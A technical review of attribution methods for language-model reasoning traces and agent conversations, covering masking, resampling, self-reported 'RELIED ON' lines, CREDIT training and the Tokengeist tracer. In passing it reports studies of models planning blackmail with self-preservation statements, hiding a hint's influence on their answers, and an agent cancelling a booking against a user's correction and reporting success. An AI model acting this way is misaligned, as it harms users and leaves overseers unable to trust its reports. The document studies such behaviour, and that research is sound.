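These links match what a reader would expect of a self-correction, but they come from one trace and people picked them out by eye. Sentence 12 also mentions a "leading zero", so its effect on sentence 66 could be partly an effect on wording. Across 20 traces, the masking scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with a measure of total effects based on resampling the trace, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues warn that masking gives the model an unnatural input, and that their analyses don't fully account for sentences with several sufficient causes.

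They also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of a result, and little to calculations. The attention a sentence received had a correlation of just 0.19 with its later effects under masking, so it is at best a low-compute first indication of which steps matter.

Steps seem to draw on the prompt more at some points in a trace than at others. Wei and colleagues divided the average score of the prompt units by the average score of all earlier units. This ratio was high for the first steps, fell gradually, and rose again to a peak about 50% to 80% of the way through the output. The peak came later on harder problems. They suggest that the model returns to the prompt to check its answer, but they have not yet tested this.

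Part of the rise could come from how Wei and colleagues calculate the ratio. Suppose ten prompt units always score 0.1 each, and the earlier reasoning steps have a constant combined score of 2 because only recent ones matter. After 20 steps, the average over all 30 units is 0.1, so the ratio is 1. After 80 steps, the average over all 90 units is 0.033, so the ratio is 3, although the prompt's influence hasn't changed. Wei and colleagues corrected a similar distortion in another of their measures. When they used sums instead of averages, the prompt's share tended to start high and then decline.

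The size of the scores differs greatly between models and subjects. The table gives the average absolute score over all pairs of units.

| Dataset | R1-Llama 8B | R1-Qwen 14B | R1-Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| MATH500 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| GPQA | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

Wei and colleagues observe that longer traces have lower scores. R1-Qwen3 8B writes the longest traces and has the lowest and generally the most evenly spread scores. Longer traces contain more pairs of distant steps, which lowers the average. They probably also contain more repetition, and removing a single step can have little effect either because nothing depends on it or because its content appears elsewhere. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that this model's steps depend less on one another.

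For R1-Llama 8B and R1-Qwen 14B, the influence of reasoning steps fell towards the end of the trace on the two mathematics datasets and rose on the other three. One possible reason is that the figures in a mathematical answer already appear in many earlier steps, while the choice between options in the other datasets may appear only near the end.

Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Counts?*, examined how reasoning steps influence the answer in five languages. They used Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, on 250 school mathematics problems per language, and scored the steps with ContextCite's random removals. In every language, the highest-scoring step was most often the last one before the answer. This is unsurprising, since the last step usually contains the final calculation.

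They also report that the last step gets too much weight, particularly when the answer is wrong. They fitted a line to the scores from the first step to the last, and it was steeper for wrong answers in English, German and Bengali but slightly less steep in French and Chinese. The Bengali result means little, because the model got only 3.6% of the problems right and wrote 1.04 steps on average, so most traces had no separate first and last step to compare. The analysis also left out the 46% of English responses that didn't follow the required format.

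In a smaller test with eight problems per language, Ferrao and colleagues scored tokens by their gradients and summed the scores within each step. They also changed the questions, for example from "He buys 2 more cans of tennis balls" to "He does not buy 2 more cans of tennis balls". The model got only 2 of 8 of these negated problems right, but the last step still had the most influence on the answer. A high score on the last step therefore does not show whether the model understood the question.

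## Removing an input and letting the model reason again

Researchers measure the total effect of a prompt sentence by removing it and letting the model write a new trace. The new trace can't copy a figure from a sentence that the model never read, so the removal cuts off every route from that sentence to the answer.

The drawback of letting the model reason again is noise. Models write traces by random sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different traces and answers, and it takes repeated runs to estimate how often each answer comes up. When the text is fixed, one run gives the exact probability of the recorded answer.

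### How many traces it takes

Suppose a model answers "bacterial infection" in 70 of 100 runs with a patient's full record, and in 60 of 100 runs without the line about the fever. The estimated total effect of that line is 0.10, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.067 .$$

The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the fever may have made no difference. The table shows what the same frequencies would imply with fewer or more runs.

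| Runs with each prompt | Standard error | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | −0.32 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.067 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If deleting "Ann has 12 apples" lowers the probability of "14" from 0.98 to 0.03, ten runs with each prompt will almost certainly show the drop. Small effects take many more, because halving the error requires four times as many runs. A record of 20 sentences needs 21 sets of runs, one for the full record and one for each deletion, which comes to 21,000 traces at 1,000 per set. Even if none of the 20 sentences mattered, about one of the 95% confidence intervals would exclude zero by chance.

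Removing information the problem needs, such as the number of apples, makes it unsolvable. Even if the model reasons again, the experiment then partly measures how the model reacts to an impossible problem. The method works best with optional information, such as a user's guess, because the question still makes sense without it.

### The model's own statement as an attribution

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used optional information of this kind in *Did the Model Use That?* to test whether models can report what their answers depended on. A typical prompt contained a trivia question and the remark "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They instructed the model to end its answer with a line that began "RELIED ON:" and named any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". This line is a simple form of input attribution that scores each supplied item 1 or 0.

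Zhou and colleagues graded the line by removing the item and running the model four more times. They called the item influential if the model had originally given the answer the item pointed to and at most one of the new runs gave that answer. They called it non-influential if the model had not originally given that answer, or if at least three of the new runs gave it. They left out the cases where exactly two did.

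This rule is narrower than the total effect. A wrong suggestion that prompts the model to correct itself counts as non-influential, because the answer doesn't match the suggestion. Four runs also give a noisy result when the model is unsure of the answer. Suppose it gives answer X in 30% of runs whether or not the user suggests X. The suggestion has no effect, but it still counts as influential about 20% of the time (a 30% chance that the original answer matches, times a 65% chance that at most one of the four new runs does). In those cases, a correct attribution of "none" is scored as a mistake.

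The omission rate is the share of influential items that the line omits, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential items that it includes. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two rates, so a model that always writes "none" gets 0.50. The table gives results for user suggestions on 1,708 questions and covers three of the four smaller models that Zhou and colleagues later trained, among others.

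| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 44% | 19% | 0.69 |
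| Qwen3-14B, after training | 26% | 12% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before training | 78% | 15% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, after training | 25% | 15% | 0.80 |

Nine of the eleven frontier models omitted between 69% and 99% of the influential suggestions. The two exceptions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, named many suggestions that had made no difference. Some of the omissions may be labelling errors of the kind described above, especially for models that suggestions rarely influence. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases in about 3,400 prompts, so a modest number of uncertain questions could account for a noticeable share of those cases.

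Accuracy also varied with the source of the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions, but its balanced accuracy was 0.96 for an answer key in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

### What counterfactual training changed

The training method, CREDIT, uses the re-runs to work out what each "RELIED ON" line in a model's own responses should have contained. It corrects those lines, leaves the reasoning and answers unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on the result. On a separate test set of 105 questions, Qwen3-8B went from omitting every influential suggestion to omitting 14%, while its false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. A control model trained on the same lines in shuffled order stayed at chance, so learning the format was not enough.

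These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. That rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. The rule can do no better than chance among answers that agree with the suggestion, so those are the informative cases. In those cases, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.74 on the larger question set. The trained line contains information about dependence, but much less than the overall scores indicate.

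Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning instead. The acknowledgments in the trace then had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50. CREDIT training was followed by the reverse problem. When the trace contained a draft of the line, the final version contradicted it 26% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Evidently, either the final line or the trace can be accurate when the other is not, so neither can safely replace the other.

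The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for search results from 0.72 to 0.53, apparently because the model had learned to name either suggestions or nothing. Training on four kinds of information improved results on all four and on some new kinds, but not on notes in the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model observes its own workings. As an attribution method, the line requires little computation and no access to the model's internals, but it covers only whole items and does not trace an item's influence through the reasoning.

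### Restarting from the middle of a trace

The same idea works for a reasoning step. Researchers cut the trace just before the step, let the model continue many times, and compare the answers with those from continuations that keep the step. Bogdan and colleagues, whose sentence-masking scores hold the text fixed, also ran this experiment. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten hard mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25–75% of the time. They sampled 100 continuations from every sentence position, so a typical trace of 144 sentences took about 14,400 continuations.

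When the model restarts just before a sentence, it often writes the same thing again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations whose new sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original $S_i$, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of the sentence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T_i \text{ differs from } S_i)\ \|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S_i)\,\big],$$

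the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions. It compares the sentence with what the model might otherwise have written at that point, and not with a gap in the text.

Plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, had higher importance on average than calculations and recalled facts. Interrupting the trace at each sentence and forcing an immediate answer gave a different ranking, with calculations first. This difference makes sense because a calculation supplies the number that an immediate answer needs, but if the calculation is removed and the plan to do it is still in the trace, the model will usually do it again. In the problem about the binary digits of 66666, the expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point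 did not show this rise, because the model had not done the conversion yet.

Removing a step from fixed text can similarly miss its influence. Once the trace contains the conversion and its result, deleting the plan behind them may hardly affect the answer. But if the model reasons again without the plan, it may never do the conversion. This helps explain why the masking and resampling scores agreed only weakly, although noise in the resampling scores also lowers the agreement.

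The noise is worst when few continuations differ from the original, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about estimates based on fewer than ten. Noise also inflates the scores, because a divergence cannot be negative. With two roughly balanced answers and 100 continuations on each side, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01, which rises to about 0.055 with only ten continuations on one side. This bias should raise the scores of calculations more than those of plans, because the model tends to rewrite calculations in the same way, so it is unlikely to explain why plans scored higher.

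Resampling can also show how one step affects another. In a problem about counting the digits in a book's page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of several later sentences that checked the work by 0.25 to 0.32. An earlier sentence that summed up the count of 4s lowered the probability of rechecking that count by 0.22. CAGE would have to record that negative influence as zero.

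### When the removed content comes back

A model may also restate a removed idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues handle this by resampling again each time the idea returns. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds needed to eliminate its idea. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

In the blackmail scenarios, the original measure gave all kinds of sentence fairly similar importance, while the stricter one rated plans well above the rest. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero with 100 continuations.

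The result for plans is less certain, because the filter selects continuations by what happens after the removal. A trace that never mentions threatening anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of what the first mention of the plan contributed. The filter could therefore account for some of the high importance of plans. The finding about self-preservation doesn't have this problem, since a model can plan blackmail without mentioning its own survival.

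Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting sentences that express doubts or ethical concerns into a trace. Some sentences were written by hand or taken from other traces, and others were sampled from the model at the point of insertion. The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while the sampled ones changed it much more and in some cases reduced it to zero. The model often ignored sentences that didn't fit the surrounding text, so experiments that edit a trace by hand can make the reasoning look less influential than it is.

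Another experiment measured how much of a prompt sentence's influence on the answer is carried by the reasoning trace. The prompt for a multiple-choice question included a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions where the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of the trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence.

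They conclude that the hint nudged the reasoning a little at many points. The gradual rise is only partial evidence for this, because they had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer. A useful control would be traces that reached the same answer without any hint, since these might show a similar rise. Their word counts support the conclusion more directly, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. If the hint's influence is spread across many points, iterated attribution has to recover it from many small scores on sentences that never mention the hint.

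### Asking again with one step missing

Resampling at this scale is hard to afford with large commercial models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a much less expensive test that needs only a model's public interface. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. "Necessity" is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. "Sufficiency" is the share of sentences that were enough, alone with the question, for the model to give its original answer. The first version of the study, *The illusion of reasoning*, covered 13 models, and the current version covers 16.

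| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, school maths | Sufficiency, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write "decorative" reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter. Their test does not measure a step's total effect, though, because the other steps stay in place. An unchanged answer may mean that the model never used the step, or that the remaining text made the step redundant.

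It may also mean that the model solved the problem again. Kimi-K2.5 got only 2% of the maths problems right when it had to answer directly, but it recovered its original answer 91% of the time when given the problem and a single step. Most single steps can't contain the final result, so the model probably reasoned again in its reply. For the film reviews, the model could reread the review, so any step could add little.

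Basu and Chakraborty reply to the redundancy objection with a calculation. If a model had $k$ separate lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer, removing a step could disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity should be at most $1/k$. They infer that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 lines of reasoning, which is absurd. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on necessity, so a value of 0.1% is compatible with any $k$ up to 1,000. Two lines of reasoning are enough to bring necessity to zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

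The high scores may be inflated. The film-review task has only two possible answers, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time, which suggests that many of its replies were empty or unreadable and were counted as changed answers. A similar error had already occurred during the study. Correcting the program that reads the answers lowered Claude Opus's necessity on a news task from 73% to 3.5%. The conclusion about reinforcement learning also depends on classifying Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained with it. xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, and Basu and Chakraborty based the classification on its behaviour in these tests.

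Changing the surrounding text can help distinguish unused steps from redundant ones. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step twice, once with the rest of the trace intact and once with it disturbed. A redundant step should matter more in the second test, when the model can't use the other copies, while an unused step should matter in neither. The two tests gave different results for the same steps. Many steps still had very low combined scores, including about 35% of those written by Kimi-K2.6.

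Inserting an error is a harsher test than removing a step, because the error points towards a different answer. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini reports that in roughly a fifth of trials with eleven frontier models, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. An unchanged answer is ambiguous here too, because the model may have noticed the error and corrected it.

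### Testing iterated attribution on new traces

Walker and Ewetz evaluated CAGE, and Pan and colleagues evaluated FlashTrace, with the original output held fixed. Their deletion tests therefore can't show whether the attribution scores predict what happens when the model reasons again. A direct test would remove each prompt sentence in turn, generate many new traces, and compare the measured effects with the scores.

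The number of traces limits how well any attribution method can score. Suppose the true total effects of the sentences in a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answer has a probability of about 0.6 after a removal. With ten traces per removal, even perfect attribution scores would have a correlation of only about 0.54 with the measured effects. With 100 traces per removal, the correlation rises to about 0.90, but testing 100 prompts of 20 sentences then takes 200,000 traces, plus those for the full prompts. The designs of Zhou and colleagues need far fewer because they only have to classify each item as influential or not. Those labels could also be used to grade attribution scores.

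The test should also average the attribution scores over several traces from the full prompt, because an iterated method explains only one trace at a time. If a sentence's scores vary widely between traces, a mismatch with the total effect may be weak evidence about whether the method explained any one trace correctly.

Single-pass and iterated attribution would need to use the same base method and explain the same target, the answer alone. Otherwise the comparison would repeat the problem in the existing deletion tests, where some methods explained more of the measured text than others. The test also needs simple baselines, such as a search for words that the prompt and the answer share, and the model's own "RELIED ON" line. *ICE* (2026) recommends comparing step removals with random ones and correcting for the number of comparisons, and both would apply here.

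The most informative prompts would be ones where chained direct effects should differ from total effects. An instruction such as "Reason in French" would test whether CAGE scores some inputs too high, and a number in the prompt that the trace repeats several times would test whether it scores others too low.

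## Tracing sources through recorded agent conversations

A model that works as an agent spreads its reasoning over a conversation in which it exchanges messages with a user and calls tools, such as a booking database, whose results become part of its input. Each message, tool call or tool result is a turn. A claim in a late turn may depend on something from twenty turns earlier that the agent has since looked up, summarised and restated.

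*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline help desk. In turn 28, the agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". It had worked out in turn 24 that the customer was eligible, using a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance field in a record a tool returned in turn 9. The agent had found that record through a series of lookups starting from the user ID in turn 3. Single-pass attribution gives its highest score to turn 27, where a tool confirms the cancellation but returns nothing about insurance. It misses turns 3 and 23 altogether.

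This is also absorption, but here the text between the source and the answer includes tool results as well as the model's own writing. Tang and colleagues call it provenance collapse.

### How Tokengeist works back through the turns

Tokengeist (Microsoft Research, July 2026, since revised) applies iterated attribution to whole turns. It starts from a few chosen words in one of the agent's messages. A base method scores every earlier sentence for its influence on those words. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and Tokengeist keeps the top three turns.

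The next step depends on who produced each of those turns. The trace stops at a user message or system prompt, because that text came from outside the agent. A tool result also came from outside, but the agent requested it, so Tokengeist adds a fixed link from the result to the call that produced it and continues from the call. If the agent wrote the turn, Tokengeist runs the base method again to explain that turn from the text before it. The trace can extend up to eight links from the starting point.

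Finally, Tokengeist prunes the graph. At each turn, it keeps only the links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest one. If three earlier turns score 0.40, 0.36 and 0.10, it keeps the links to the first two. Tang and colleagues use a relative threshold because raw scores are not comparable between different parts of a conversation.

Tokengeist maps which turns drew on which. It doesn't multiply scores along paths as CAGE does, and it doesn't give each source a share of influence. This avoids the problems of chained products, but the map can't show whether the customer's health reason mattered more than the insurance field.

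The trace also becomes less specific after the first step, because Tokengeist starts by explaining a few words but then explains entire turns. If turn 24 had also mentioned a baggage allowance, the trace could follow that information back too, even though it was irrelevant to the refund. CAGE has the same problem with sentences that state two facts.

### MTCABench and its reference graphs

To test Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a set of 3,970 target spans (the words to explain) from 685 conversations. Of these spans, 683 come from ConFETTI, a collection of 109 dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels or arranging medical appointments. The other 3,287 come from 576 airline and retail simulations in TauBench. (The paper's abstract gives slightly lower totals, apparently from an earlier stage of annotation.) Each span has a reference graph that traces it to its original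 sources. The longest chain has 17 links, and the most common depth is 3 in ConFETTI and 7 in TauBench.

Language models did most of the annotation. GPT-5.4 picked the spans, with instructions to prefer specific facts such as dates, amounts and ID numbers. GPT-5.4 and three later GPT models each drew a graph for every span, with instructions to link a turn to an earlier one only if the earlier content was "causally necessary" to produce it. For most spans, the final graph is one that had exactly the same turns as another model's graph. One of the researchers settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

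An automatic check found formal defects in 18.9% of GPT-5.4's original graphs, such as quotations that did not appear in the cited turn or links that ran forward in time. None of the final graphs has such a defect, but a graph can pass this check and still link the wrong turns.

Human review provides some evidence on that point. The three researchers graded GPT-5.4's graphs for 100 spans and judged 95% of them correct or nearly so. They gave identical grades in 64 cases and otherwise disagreed mostly about how serious a defect was. The paper reports almost perfect agreement (mean kappa of 0.97), but only after the reviewers had adjudicated their differences. No one drew a graph from scratch, so the review partly tests plausibility. Reviewers may accept a graph that looks sensible even if they would have drawn a different one.

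### Source recall and edge scores

The main measures are source recall and edge F1. Source recall is the percentage of the original sources in the reference graph that a method finds. Edge F1, which is computed on the links between turns, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a method's links that are right) and recall (the share of the reference links that it finds).

Tang and colleagues tested four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With averaged attention weights as the base method, source recall was 11–38% for a single pass and 82–94% for Tokengeist, depending on the model and dataset. The paper's conclusion presents these ranges as general results for Tokengeist, but results vary more widely with other base methods. The table shows averages over the four models, with the single-pass result before each arrow and the Tokengeist result after it.

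| Base method | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 38.4 → 70.3 | 18.8 → 52.5 | 33.7 → 91.9 | 15.4 → 86.9 |
| AT2 | 40.2 → 72.4 | 18.1 → 54.5 | 39.1 → 92.5 | 19.9 → 86.2 |
| AttnTrace | 24.5 → 42.5 | 11.8 → 20.8 | 46.8 → 86.6 | 28.1 → 64.8 |
| ContextCite | 38.1 → 65.8 | 17.1 → 48.6 | 39.1 → 83.9 | 24.0 → 78.2 |
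| Text similarity | 26.7 → 37.4 | 10.3 → 14.7 | 58.5 → 80.7 | 39.8 → 76.5 |

AttnTrace collects attention over 30 random subsets of the context. Text similarity compares the meaning of two passages using a small separate model, without running the model under study.

Every base method improves with iteration, but the size of the improvement partly depends on how the test is scored. Source recall has no penalty for naming too many turns, so a method that listed every earlier user message and system prompt would find every source. A single pass can return at most three turns, because Tokengeist's limit also applies to it, and pruning often leaves fewer. On TauBench, Tokengeist builds graphs of about 18 turns. A fairer comparison would let the single pass return as many turns as Tokengeist.

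Edge F1 penalises wrong links, but a single pass can only draw links from the target. If the reference graph is a chain of six links, a perfect single pass finds one of them, for a precision of 1, a recall of 1/6 and an F1 of about 29%. The low single-pass scores on TauBench are therefore close to what the format allows. Single-pass methods did well on targets one link away from their source but fell below 35% on longer chains, where Tokengeist reached 70%.

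Tokengeist's own edge scores are more informative than the gap. Even with the better base methods, its F1 on TauBench is only 50 to 55, so many links are missing or wrong.

### Separating iteration from the rule for tool results

Linking a tool result to its call requires no attribution, so Tang and colleagues also tested a single attribution pass with only a rule that adds these links. With averaged attention, the rule raised edge F1 on ConFETTI from 38.4 to 56.7, more than half of the gain to Tokengeist's 70.3. On TauBench, it accounted for about a third of the gain, but source recall rose only from 15.4% to 16.2%, compared with 86.9% for Tokengeist. Reaching the original sources in these longer conversations evidently requires repeated attribution.

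This control probably understates how much the rule contributes to edge F1. A single pass can apply the rule only to the tool results it finds in its one step, while Tokengeist applies it at every depth. In a chain that alternates between tool calls and their results, up to half of the links come from the rule. About 96% of the targets have a tool call somewhere on their path.

Pruning affects edge F1 much more than branching does. On a held-out part of ConFETTI, following only the strongest earlier turn at each step gave an edge F1 of 72.9, and following two raised it to 73.6. Keeping all three turns at every step without pruning lowered it to 49.0.

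Adding links improved edge F1 only up to about four links on ConFETTI and eight on TauBench, close to the average depths of their reference graphs. In FlashTrace, extra hops barely improved deletion scores. Much of this difference comes from the measures, because an added link can raise edge F1 if it appears in the reference graph, while an added hop improves a deletion score only if it changes the ranking of the prompt.

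ContextCite is a useful comparison because it measures the effect of removing text. In edge F1, it came close to averaged attention on ConFETTI and did better for two of the four models on TauBench, but it found fewer original sources in every case. One likely reason is that it used 64 random removals, too few to estimate every sentence's effect well in a ConFETTI conversation, which typically has 77 sentences. It also took 70 seconds per target on TauBench, compared with about 1.2 for averaged attention.

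The similar edge scores are some evidence that the links reflect more than a quirk of attention weights. But ContextCite keeps the later text fixed, so each link captures only a direct effect. It also measures the effect on the model that reads the transcript, which in these tests was not the model that wrote it.

### Distance in turns and distance in links

Tang and colleagues also report how often a turn in the reference graph receives a score above zero. On TauBench, single-pass methods give such a score to around 70% of turns one link from the target, less than 20% at two links, and close to zero beyond three. The rate also falls below 10% for turns more than five turns back. Tokengeist's rate stays above 75% out to 15 turns.

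This is probably not the raw signal, although the paper describes it that way. Attention weights come from a softmax, so they are always positive, and every earlier turn should get a score above zero. A zero almost certainly means that the turn fell outside the top three. The figures therefore show how quickly a single pass stops selecting the relevant turns, not that those turns lose their influence.

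Sources many links away also tend to be many turns away, and language models may use distant text less well. To separate the two effects, Tang and colleagues grouped the original sources by the number of links and the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of sources in each group that single-pass attention found on TauBench.

| Links from the target | 1–4 turns back | 5–9 turns back | 10 or more turns back |
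|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| 2–3 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 or more | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

Among nearby sources, recovery falls from 59.1% when the source is one link away to 21.0% when it is two or three links away. (The 3.3% below it comes from only 15 sources.) This supports the explanation that intermediate turns hide the original. Tang and colleagues say distance in turns matters far less, which fits ConFETTI better than TauBench, where recovery of sources one link away falls by two thirds as they get further back in the conversation.

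### Where information came from, and what the model used

The reference graphs record where the information in a claim came from, which can differ from what the model used to write the claim. If a model has memorised the apple puzzle and always prints "14", such a graph would still link "14" to Ann's 12 apples, because the figures in the calculation come from there.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution compares the content of an output with that of a source, so it would remain valid if another model had produced the same text. A contributive attribution identifies what helped to produce the output, although the paper applies the term to training data. MTCABench's graphs are closer to the corroborative kind because the annotators had only the transcript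 to work from, even though they were instructed to judge causal necessity.

With Tokengeist's tracing, text similarity found 76.5% of the original sources on TauBench and 80.7% on ConFETTI, without looking inside the model. This supports Tang and colleagues' claim that iteration causes the gain, but it also means that high source recall on this benchmark is weak evidence of faithfulness. Edge F1 separates the methods better, since text similarity scored only 14.7 on TauBench, but the links it counts as correct are still ones that annotators inferred from the text.

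In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports that it succeeded. The reference graph traces the report to the original request, on the assumption that the agent was still following it. This is the most natural reading of the transcript, but the agent might instead have misread the correction, which mentions the flight in order to exclude it. Rerunning the agent without the original request would help decide between these explanations.

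Finding the outdated request may be useful to someone debugging the system either way. On the targets with errors like this one, Tokengeist with averaged attention had an F1 score of 0.66 for finding where the error entered the conversation, compared with 0.16 for a single pass.

The graphs can also omit sources that the model used. The agent had the airline's or shop's policy in its instructions, but the recorded TauBench conversations don't include it, so the annotators didn't mark the policy as a source for claims that restate it. The promise of a refund in turn 28 presumably depended on a rule about what travel insurance covers, but a method that detected that rule's influence would get no credit for it.

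Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) state in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that their benchmark's reference sources describe the visible record, not causes inside the acting model. These sources depend on what is being asked about an action. When an agent cancels a reservation, its choice to cancel may rest on a policy and the user's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the user's first request. Their method uses gradients from a small separate model to score the history. For some actions by open-weight agents, certain separate models ranked the reference sources better than the acting model did, even though they were less likely to choose the same actions. That would be surprising if the references recorded what the acting model had used, although noisy gradients could also explain part of the result.

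*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses more causal language. Its benchmark marks one component as the root cause of each of 1,351 agent behaviours. As in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), the components are pieces of the agent's history, such as a user message or a tool's output. One baseline reveals the history piece by piece and scores each component by how much it raises the probability of the behaviour. It ranked the marked cause first for 62% of ordinary task actions but only 34% of unsafe ones. From the labels alone, we can't tell whether the baseline is poor at explaining unsafe actions or the marked causes influenced the model less than the annotators thought.

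### When the same model writes and attributes

In the main tests, the attributing models did not write the conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in TauBench, and people wrote the ConFETTI dialogues. The attention weights therefore show how a small model processes finished text written by others.

Tang and colleagues answer this objection by replaying the conversations. They kept the user messages and tool results but had Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B regenerate every agent turn. Each new tool call had to match the recorded one, or the recorded result would no longer follow from it. Between 44% and 51% of the calls matched. The researchers then annotated the new transcripts and kept only the targets whose whole path the model had written itself.

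| Model and dataset | Targets | Edge F1 | Source recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ConFETTI | 291 | 52.5 → 83.0 | 70.1 → 97.5 |
| Qwen, ConFETTI | 242 | 49.6 → 79.8 | 63.9 → 93.7 |
| Llama, TauBench | 398 | 32.1 → 58.7 | 31.3 → 89.3 |
| Qwen, TauBench | 319 | 34.7 → 65.0 | 27.0 → 90.8 |

Tokengeist with averaged attention still beats the single pass in every case, so the mismatch between models did not create its advantage. The gap in source recall on ConFETTI is about half as large as before, mainly because the single pass does much better. The remaining targets have shorter chains, which probably explains part of this. The text is not entirely natural, because the researchers chose the replies most similar to the recorded ones and, in 16–20% of cases, told the model which kind of turn to write.

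They also compared the attention weights from rereading 36 of these turns with those from when the model wrote them, and found them practically identical. This shows that the method recovers the right attention weights, but not that a turn with a high weight changed what the model wrote. The replay used the same kind of reference graph, so it doesn't show what the model used either.

The match depended on having the operator's system prompt. When the researchers left it out, the three highest-scoring sources stayed the same in at most one turn in twelve. An auditor who has the right model and the complete conversation, but not the system prompt, could therefore get a different set of sources.
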